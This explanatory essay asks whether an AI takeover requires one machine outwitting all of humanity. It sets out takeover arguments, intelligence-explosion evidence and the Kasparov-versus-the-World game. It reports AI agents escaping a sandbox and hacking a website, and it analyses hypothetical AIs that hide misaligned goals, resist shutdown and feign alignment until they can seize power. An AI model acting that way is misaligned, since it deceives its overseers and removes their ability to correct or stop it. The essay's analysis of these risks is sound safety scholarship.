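# Does an AI takeover require a machine that outwits all of humanity?

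## What does it mean to say that an AI would have to outwit billions of people?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the possibility for years, but it drew much wider public attention in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and accused both in a post of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post received over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic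 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. In a follow-up that NDTV quoted, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a future superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". This dismayed Ball, who thinks the industry has taught the public to accept its framing (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Fortune (2026) reported some sceptics' view that AI companies talk up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. Other sceptics asked how AI would wipe out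 humanity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) was willing to suppose that machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, but still saw no worked-out account of how that would lead to human extinction. Archer (2026) raised the same problem in a personal newsletter, *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, pointing out that the machines would have to deal with more than eight billion people.

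People on both sides of the debate tend to picture a contest of wits between one machine and everybody else. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reported the fear in those terms, as a risk that grows "once AI can outsmart" humans. Whether a takeover has to look like that depends on what the machine must achieve and on what "outwit" means.

### Kinds of AI

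Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. The term sets only a minimum, so an AI far more capable than any human also qualifies. Human-level AI is AGI that is only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer. A superintelligence far outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

Real AI systems don't fit neatly into these categories. National Geographic quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advising people to stop asking whether AI has passed the AGI threshold, because machine abilities develop so unevenly. An AI might break into computers better than any human and still manage a warehouse poorly. This matters for takeover arguments, which are often framed in terms of general intelligence even though they rely on a few specific abilities.

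A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want. An AI can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. Its behaviour only has to keep steering towards some outcome when circumstances change, as a chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

### Escape, takeover and extinction

Escape means that an AI runs or acts outside the limits its operators set, whether or not it then gains wider power. This has already happened. Shortly before Coxon's post, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had got out of their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini observed that this would be a crime if a human were involved. The incident fell far short of a takeover, since OpenAI continued to run its business and governments continued to function.

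Takeover, as defined above, can happen with or without any deaths. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. It is broader than takeover, because people could lose that ability by force or by gradually handing decisions over. Extinction is the death of every human being. People blur the three in public argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people who speak of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Two people who both put the risk at "10 percent" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

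Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him as writing that in that case "most people could die". He treats death as a possible consequence of losing control, and for most people rather than everyone.

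Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described how a three-person team examined whether an AI that set out to exterminate humanity could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged extinction immensely hard to bring about but possible if, among other conditions, the AI could keep operating with no humans to support it.

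A takeover does not require everyone to die. Suppose that AI systems controlled the power grids, the payment networks and most weapons, and could overrule any government, but still relied on human technicians to replace worn-out parts. That would be a takeover, and the AI systems would have a practical reason to keep the technicians alive. Marcus and Archer's objection that killing eight billion people would be difficult therefore counts much more against Hubinger's claim about extinction than against takeover. Equally, anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to show more than that it could seize control.

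### Five steps that takeover arguments share

The philosophical literature contains several versions of the case for takeover. The best known, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, features a single superhuman mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a typical version that includes an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability as AI improves AI. Other versions do without the explosion, or without the single mind. What remains when one removes the optional parts is roughly this:

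1. Someone builds a capable AI.
2. The AI has goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Those goals give it reason to seek power.
4. It gets the means to take power.
5. Humans fail to stop it.

How capable the AI has to be is left blank in step 1, and much of the disagreement is about how to fill it in. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects one way of doing so. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, explained that today's agents are ordinary programs that describe their goal and situation to a language model, carry out whatever it suggests, and repeat. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own. Yet he also thinks that nobody needs superintelligence to do enormous harm, and that agents with hacking tools and no supervision are dangerous already. His doubt applies to one design and one level of ability,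 so it does not touch an argument that starts from human-level AI. (Nor, of course, does enormous harm amount to takeover.)

People usually argue that an AI's goals would conflict with ours because it is hard to say exactly what we want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, even when he touched his food. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom they quote, does not accept that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing. If she is right, the argument fails at this step, however intelligent the machine is.

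The step from having goals to seeking power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. An AI that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes will both achieve less if someone switches them off, and both will probably achieve more with extra computers and money. Each also has a reason to resist having its goal rewritten, since a theorem-prover that becomes a shoe-seller will prove no more theorems. Swoboda and colleagues list these common means as self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own cognition and keeping one's goals intact. An AI could therefore resist shutdown without fear or malice, because shutdown would interfere with its goal.

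The thesis gives an AI a reason to seek power, but other reasons may outweigh it. If an attempt to seize power would probably fail, and failure would mean deletion, then an AI that wants to preserve itself has a reason to obey. An AI with a small task and a near deadline may gain nothing from ruling the world that it could not get more easily by finishing the task. The reason to seek power therefore grows with the chance of success, so the motive depends partly on the two remaining steps.

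Coxon wrote little about the means. In a passage that PBS quoted, he said the coming systems will be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the systems of the time could not bring about a loss of human control. Axios explained that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The same article noted recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the finding could become outdated as AI changes.

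Humans could fail at the final step in two ways. They could try to stop the AI and lose, or they could never seriously try, because they noticed too late, disagreed about what they saw or had come to depend on the system. Swoboda and colleagues' version relies on people losing, on the grounds that a superintelligence would anticipate and counter whatever they tried.

### Four meanings of "outwit"

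Conflicting goals and reasons to seek power concern an AI's motives, so "outwitting" applies only to the other three steps. Its meaning depends on which of those steps a speaker has in mind.

Sometimes it means only that the AI is smarter than any one person. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, defines superintelligence this way, as a machine better than the best human at just about everything. This *individual* reading concerns the first step, because it describes the machine that someone builds. It compares the AI with billions of people one at a time, each working alone. An AI could meet this definition by beating the best chemist at chemistry, the best negotiator at negotiating, and so on, and still do worse than a company of ten thousand people who divide up the work and catch one another's mistakes.

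On the *whole-humanity* reading, the AI has to out-think humanity as an organised whole, with its laboratories, armies, intelligence services and accumulated knowledge all working to stop it. This is the most demanding form of the final step, and it is what the sceptics' question usually brings to mind. Kaveh, a physicist, complains that writers on AI safety sometimes treat the physical world as a chessboard, where we can be sure that the stronger player will win even if we don't know how. If the comparison holds, a large enough lead in intelligence might suffice even against everybody at once. If it fails, someone has to explain how the AI would win. The reading also assumes that humanity is more united than it usually is, which makes it a strict and perhaps unrealistic test for the machine.

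A narrower possibility, the *responders* reading, is that the AI has to beat only the people who could respond in time. These might be the engineers who watch its activity, the staff of the data centre where it runs and a few officials with the authority to act. This reading also concerns the final step, but it adds a deadline, so speed may matter as much as depth of thought. A warning carried by Scientific American read, "The AI runs on a different timescale than you do", meaning that a person who has just decided to act has already lost. On this view, the AI doesn't have to outwit most of the eight billion people alive, who would learn what had happened only afterwards. But responders who are beaten at first can call in others, so beating them is enough for an escape, but enough for a takeover only if the AI can turn its head start into a lasting advantage.

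On the *resources* reading, the AI systems overpower people and need not be especially clever. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which Christiano said an AI was unlikely to appear suddenly and kill everyone. He thought the likelier path to disaster was that "we have deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", and society could no longer function without it. If all those systems then turned against people, he said, people would certainly lose. The machines in this scenario are strong because there are many of them and because humans have put them in positions that society depends on. Cleverness still matters, though. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would need to control key physical systems, and would also need the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions until it was too late.

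Any of the four readings might turn out to be what a takeover requires, and evidence about one doesn't always bear on another. A proof that no machine could out-think eight billion people acting together would not rule out Christiano's scenario, in which they never act together. And a machine that beat every expert at every intellectual task would satisfy the individual reading even if people still controlled the power stations.

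## How does the classic argument get from one superhuman mind to a takeover?

The argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

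Good was explaining how superintelligence might arrive, and he left the takeover to others. Bostrom filled in most of the rest in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, restated the danger for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI also put a shorter version online, *The Problem* (2025). These works differ in places, but one can assemble a single argument from them:

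1. Someone builds an AI that can do AI research at least as well as its makers can.
2. The AI improves itself, or builds better successors, so quickly that it becomes superintelligent before anyone can react.
3. No rival AI is close behind.
4. The AI's goals conflict with what people want, and it conceals this until nobody can stop it.
5. It is far better than people at every skill that a takeover requires.
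6. This superiority gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses that advantage to take over.

The classic argument adds four assumptions to the basic outline that all takeover arguments share: a fast rise in ability, a single leading system, concealment until the end, and superiority in every skill that matters.

Only premises 5 and 6 require an AI that is already superintelligent. A human-level AI could do the research if enough copies ran fast enough. It could also be ahead of its rivals and hide a plan, as people do. Premise 2 describes how such an AI would become superintelligent. Premise 6 requires superintelligence only because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares derive the AI's power from its superior mind. An AI might get comparable power from sheer numbers or from a position of trust.

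### Bostrom's route from ability to power

Bostrom described the takeover in four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, programmers build a "seed AI" and do most of the work of improving it. The recursive self-improvement phase starts once the AI is better at AI design than the programmers, and its ability rises rapidly. During covert preparation, it makes a plan and gathers resources while pretending to cooperate. In the overt implementation phase, it is strong enough to stop pretending. It might then attack people directly, or cover the planet with factories and solar panels until nobody could live there.

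To get through these phases, the AI needs six abilities that Bostrom called cognitive superpowers: intelligence amplification (making AI smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification matters most, because the AI can use it to acquire the others. In an example that Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, an AI works out how to build tiny machines from proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks somebody to get them to mix what the laboratories send. The plan takes skill at handling people as well as scientific skill, because the AI needs somebody to build what it designs.

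Real progress has been more uneven than this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But one of its four measures showed no speed-up. That measure came from a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have aimed their recent training at such conditions. If abilities rise mainly where developers aim for them, an AI could be superb at AI research but mediocre at persuasion. Bostrom would reply that an AI superb at AI research would soon repair that weakness, which is true if its abilities rise fast enough.

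The case for a single leader also depends on timing. Bostrom pointed out that if the leading project is a few months ahead and the whole rise takes days, the leader will finish before the runner-up begins. If the rise takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together and none will dominate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces the same reasoning through the statements of AI companies and strategists. Many of them expect a developer with even a small lead in automated research to keep pulling further ahead. It could then use that lead to launch cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, build missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, or deploy huge swarms of drones. These people mostly have in mind a country that stays in control of its AI, whereas in the takeover argument the AI itself gains the decisive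 strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on an intelligence explosion. Their argument depends little on whether superintelligence comes from self-improvement or from companies training bigger models. They argue that nobody chooses an AI system's goals, because companies grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. A superintelligence with goals foreign to ours, they argue, would have other uses for the matter and energy that people live on. They predict that it would win without claiming to know how, much as someone can bet on a chess grandmaster without knowing the moves.

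Their book contains one illustrative story, about an AI called Sable. Sable copies itself out of its developer's control, gathers money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease. It becomes superintelligent only late in the story, so even in the best-known recent statement of the classic case, the takeover is well under way by then.

Still, a fast rise supports most of the other premises. An AI that improves quickly leaves rivals behind, has to hide its goals for less time, and turns its skill at research into skill at everything else.

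### When does self-improvement speed up?

Bostrom defined an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). An AI that does its own research raises the effort as it gets better. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the resistance rises too, and an intelligence explosion happens only if the effort rises faster.

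A simplified formula makes this easier to see. Suppose that AIs do all the research, and that whenever their ability doubles, they get twice as much research done per month. Let *d* be the factor by which each doubling of ability takes more research than the one before. Then:

next doubling time = last doubling time × *d* / 2

If *d* is below 2, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *d* is above 2, each takes longer.

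Progress accelerates if the first doubling takes 12 months and *d* is 1.5. The next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the one after that 6.75, and the one after that about 5. Ten doublings, which increase ability about a thousandfold, take less than four years. The formula even implies infinite ability by month 48. That can't happen, so something outside the formula has to slow progress before then, but we can't use the formula to predict when.

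Now let *d* be 3. The first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 18, 27 and more than 40 months, and all ten take about 113 years. The AIs do more research every year, but the difficulty of the research grows faster than their effort.

The value of *d* also affects whether the leader stays alone. Imagine two developers on identical paths, three months apart. In the accelerating case, the leader is about 17 percent ahead when the other developer starts, and by month 45 its AI is more than five times as capable. In the fading case, the lead shrinks over the same period from about 22 percent to 8 percent. (This assumes that the laggard can't steal or copy the leader's work, which in practice it might.)

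Research needs computers to run experiments, as well as researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here "labour" can be human or AI, and "compute" is the computing power available for experiments. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With 1.46 in place of 2, the doublings in the accelerating case take 12 months, then 12.3, then 12.6, and ten of them take about eleven years. Progress now slows slightly instead of accelerating, even though the AIs are as good at research as before and ideas are no harder to find.

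Some research may also be useful only if companies can keep enlarging their training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives a hypothetical example in which a new technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. AIs limited to a fixed stock of computers would miss much of that benefit. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

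The kind of research also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of each year's published methods and each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI rewriting its own code would be improving the recipes, which produced the smaller gain. It could also help collect and filter data, but at some point it may need data about the world that nobody has gathered yet.

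### Thorstad and Newport against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks acceleration on this scale would be so extraordinary that we need very good evidence before expecting it. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that keeping computer chips doubling in density on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

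That increase is steep, but not steep enough for Thorstad's argument. Chips doubled in density roughly every two years, so the 18-fold increase was spread over about 20 doublings, or around 15 percent more research for each. If AI research resembled chip research, *d* would be about 1.15, and progress would accelerate even in Greenblatt's model, where the dividing line is 1.46. For the rising difficulty of research to prevent an explosion by itself, ideas in AI would have to become harder to find much faster than ideas in chip-making did.

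Thorstad also objects that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, however much the others improve. Scarce compute is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. A further objection is that physical resources eventually run out. That must be true, but it matters for the takeover argument only if they run out before AI becomes superintelligent.

He also doubts that repeatedly doubling some technical quantity adds much intelligence. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has risen in something closer to a straight line. This is a good reason not to treat twice the computing power as twice the intelligence. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a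 linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. An intelligence explosion depends on how much more useful research an improved AI does, which neither chip density nor chess ratings measure.

Newport objected more bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), writing that we have "no idea how to create such machines" and don't even know whether they are possible. He thinks that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are missing. The AI companies answer that the models will find those innovations themselves, which he called a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

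Newport is right that nobody has a design for a superintelligence, but Good's argument only requires people to build an AI that does AI research well. Finding the design would then be that AI's task. The idea's age isn't evidence against it either. To refute it, Newport would have to show that AI systems can't contribute much to AI research, and people can measure how much they contribute. One reader replied to him that leading models scored no better than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Another reader answered that benchmarks are self-contained knowledge checks and don't measure raw intelligence. Stronger evidence appeared two months later.

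### The pretraining-loss record of November 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which companies usually keep private. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since got below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for a model at 0.76. OpenAI reported that its model at about 0.76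 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. All the models were tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

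This counts against the view that language models had run out of room to improve. It is much less clear that AI improving AI caused the progress. gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of human work, plus computing power that OpenAI hadn't been able to use.

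The long flat stretch before 2026 fits that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

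Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but general capability scores of 127 and 149.

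Loss can also start improving faster without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that overall capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR show no break in early 2026 to match the break in loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while solving a problem, so capability or loss can change without the other. Techkoll adds that estimates of the speed-up in loss range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and that Anthropic's loss shows a weaker speed-up.

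### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR also studied the feedback loop in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers examined non-public information at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) summarises the main finding as a rough doubling in the speed of progress, which METR guesses was mostly due to AI.

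Davidson splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The report made him much more confident in the first link, because a fairly modest gain in measured capability had produced a surprisingly large amount of labour. It made him only slightly more confident in the second. Anthropic's training compute hadn't been growing any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra compute, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. His view of the third link changed a little. He concludes that an explosion "could still go either way", and adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress never accelerated after that.

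Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more computers for them, and those computers also speed up research. Allowing for this, he cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. Davidson had already said that faster growth in hiring or experimental compute would weaken his conclusions.

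nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, questions whether AI assistance was the cause at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, he notes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to have helped much. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had started to train reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was just getting the same benefit later.

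Inside the companies, AI still completes much shorter tasks than forecasters had projected. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real use with the length expected from their capability scores. The expected length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An AI like that can speed up a researcher a good deal, but it's some way from the full replacement that the formula above assumes.

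The shape of these curves matters more than their steepness, because in an intelligence explosion progress should keep accelerating as each generation of AI builds the next. METR fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines, one shallow and one steep, and nostalgebraist finds the same pattern of a single step up at each company. A one-off improvement in method would produce this pattern, but with so few models to go on, the first few months of an explosion would look the same. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If gw is right about the backlog, the curve should flatten again by then.

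### If human-level AI arrives years earlier

People who make the classic argument tend to pass quickly over the period when AI is about as capable as a person. *The Problem* explicitly claimed that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it vastly better than any human. In the replies, a critic who also takes the danger of takeover seriously pointed out that this is false of chess, Go, mathematics, essays and code, where AI spent years somewhere between bad and unbeatable. A defender conceded that the wording was exaggerated but still maintained the main point, that skilled humans are nowhere near the top of the range of possible ability.

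Both can be right, but the years between human-level and superintelligent AI still change the argument. If human-level AIs exist for three years first, the superintelligence arrives in a world that already contains millions of capable machines. Some of them could watch other AIs for misbehaviour, repair the software that a takeover would exploit, or work on alignment. Several companies would probably have similar systems, so a single company would be less likely to lead alone. A misaligned AI would also have to pretend to be aligned for years, across many copies, while researchers probed it. The critic estimated that a window of this length makes a takeover about a third as likely.

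A defender of *The Problem* answered with the example of a city that raises a dragon. People can learn a great deal from the dragon while it's small, but their methods have to work the first time it is big enough to burn the city down, whether it grew up in a day or a decade. The critic agreed that there must be a first time but denied that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, the critic argued, so anyone who predicts failure has to explain why the old methods would fail in the new situation.

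A misaligned AI that can't yet win plausibly has a reason to behave well, which it loses once it can win. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it will do next, and the critic agreed that this is the frightening possibility. The value of the extra years therefore depends on whether researchers can tell a trustworthy AI from one that is waiting. An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to wait, but the people checking it may have human-level AIs to help them.

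## Can one AI be smarter than all of humanity working together?

In the classic argument, an AI surpasses people at every skill a takeover requires, and sceptics usually take this to mean surpassing all of humanity working together. How hard that would be depends on which advantages the AI has, because a large group can make up for some of them by adding members, but not all.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

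Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, summarised the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

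In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that an AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times as fast as a human, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes, so an AI could spend more than a year planning its response to a one-hour emergency meeting.

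But that AI would do only as much thinking per week as 42,000 people with 40-hour jobs, and some companies employ more people than that. A big enough group will keep up with it on a task that splits into parts people can do at the same time, but extra people don't help when each step depends on the result of the last one.

Companies and governments are already collective intelligences. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. Adding members or organising them better could produce such a system. Grace thinks a speed superintelligence could do nearly anything a comparable collective could, because it could work through the parts of a task in turn without explaining each one to a colleague.

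Extra people help least against a quality superintelligence, because if a plan depends on an idea that no human could have, adding more people won't produce it. Quality superintelligence is also the vaguest of the three forms, since nobody knows how to say that one mind is, for example, three times as good as another.

Bostrom expected that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. He said they have the same "indirect reach", although they differ in what they can do immediately. An AI may not have time to build what it lacks if people are trying to switch it off.

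### Ngo's test and the eight-billion-person case

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed measuring AI systems against people who have limited time. A t-AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking an exam or writing a short article, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or making a new scientific discovery. Ngo extended this to a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

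A 1-month AGI has to beat only most experts, but a (1 month, 1)-AGI has to beat any single human, including the best in the world. The second number, *n*, is the size of the group the AI has to beat, so an *n* of eight billion means all of humanity.

Ngo confirmed in the comments that the time limit applies only to the humans, so the AI can take as long as it needs. He also ignores how many copies of the AI are running. A system might therefore qualify as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI by working for ten years, or by running as a million copies, and neither would be much like one machine outwitting humanity in a race. Ngo doubts that this matters much in practice, because he expects an AI that can do a task at all will usually need only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

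"Working together" is harder to interpret. Eight billion people can't exchange a word in one second, so they are hardly a group. In a year they could do an enormous amount if someone organised them, but nobody has ever organised all of humanity around one task. An AI that beats people as they are now organised might still lose to the same people with perfect coordination, and Ngo's definition doesn't specify which comparison he means.

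### Kasparov versus the World

The closest thing to a real test of one mind against the world is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played White against anyone who wanted to vote on Microsoft's gaming website. Kasparov moved every other day, and the World Team then had 18 hours to vote on its reply, according to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999). Four players aged 14 to 19 coached the team, and each recommended a move.

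About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 percent of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The remaining few hundred used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 became regular analysts. Without guidance, the crowd would have played terribly. Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that on one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves.

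Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, did the most to organise the team. She collected ideas from the bulletin board and from grandmasters, and published a tree of possible moves and replies so that people didn't repeat one another's work. On move 10 she proposed a new queen move, which Kasparov called "a great move". The World Team followed every recommendation she made from then until move 50.

Then the organisation began to fail. On move 51, Krush's choice lost narrowly to a weaker move, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, but one team member disproved it by casting 5 percent of the votes on a later move. On move 58, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

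The game was already lost by then. Later analysis found that the World Team could still have drawn until move 54, when it voted to advance a pawn and gave Kasparov a forced win that could have taken another 83 moves. Krush had recommended the pawn move, but another coach, 16-year-old Étienne Bacrot, had recommended the queen move that would have held the draw.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the game. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, treats it as the classic example of a crowd failing to combine its intelligence well enough to beat one better player. Nielsen thinks it proves the power of collaboration, because the team played far better than any of its members could have. Kasparov said he put more energy into this game than into any other and often couldn't tell who was winning. Nielsen also points out that an earlier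 world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had crushed a much less well-coordinated World Team.

The game is only weak evidence that one mind can beat the world. Kasparov had advice from strong players and chess programs, and he read the World Team's public discussions. The team also didn't have the strength of thousands of players. One chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay argued that a few grandmasters did most of the useful work, and put Kasparov only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. Good organisation nearly closed that gap, but nobody knows whether it would help against an opponent ten times as far ahead.

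### Does human power come from individual intelligence?

The World Team could hardly pass on what it learned, because the game ended after four months. Human societies have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, and several writers think this matters more than how clever any individual is.

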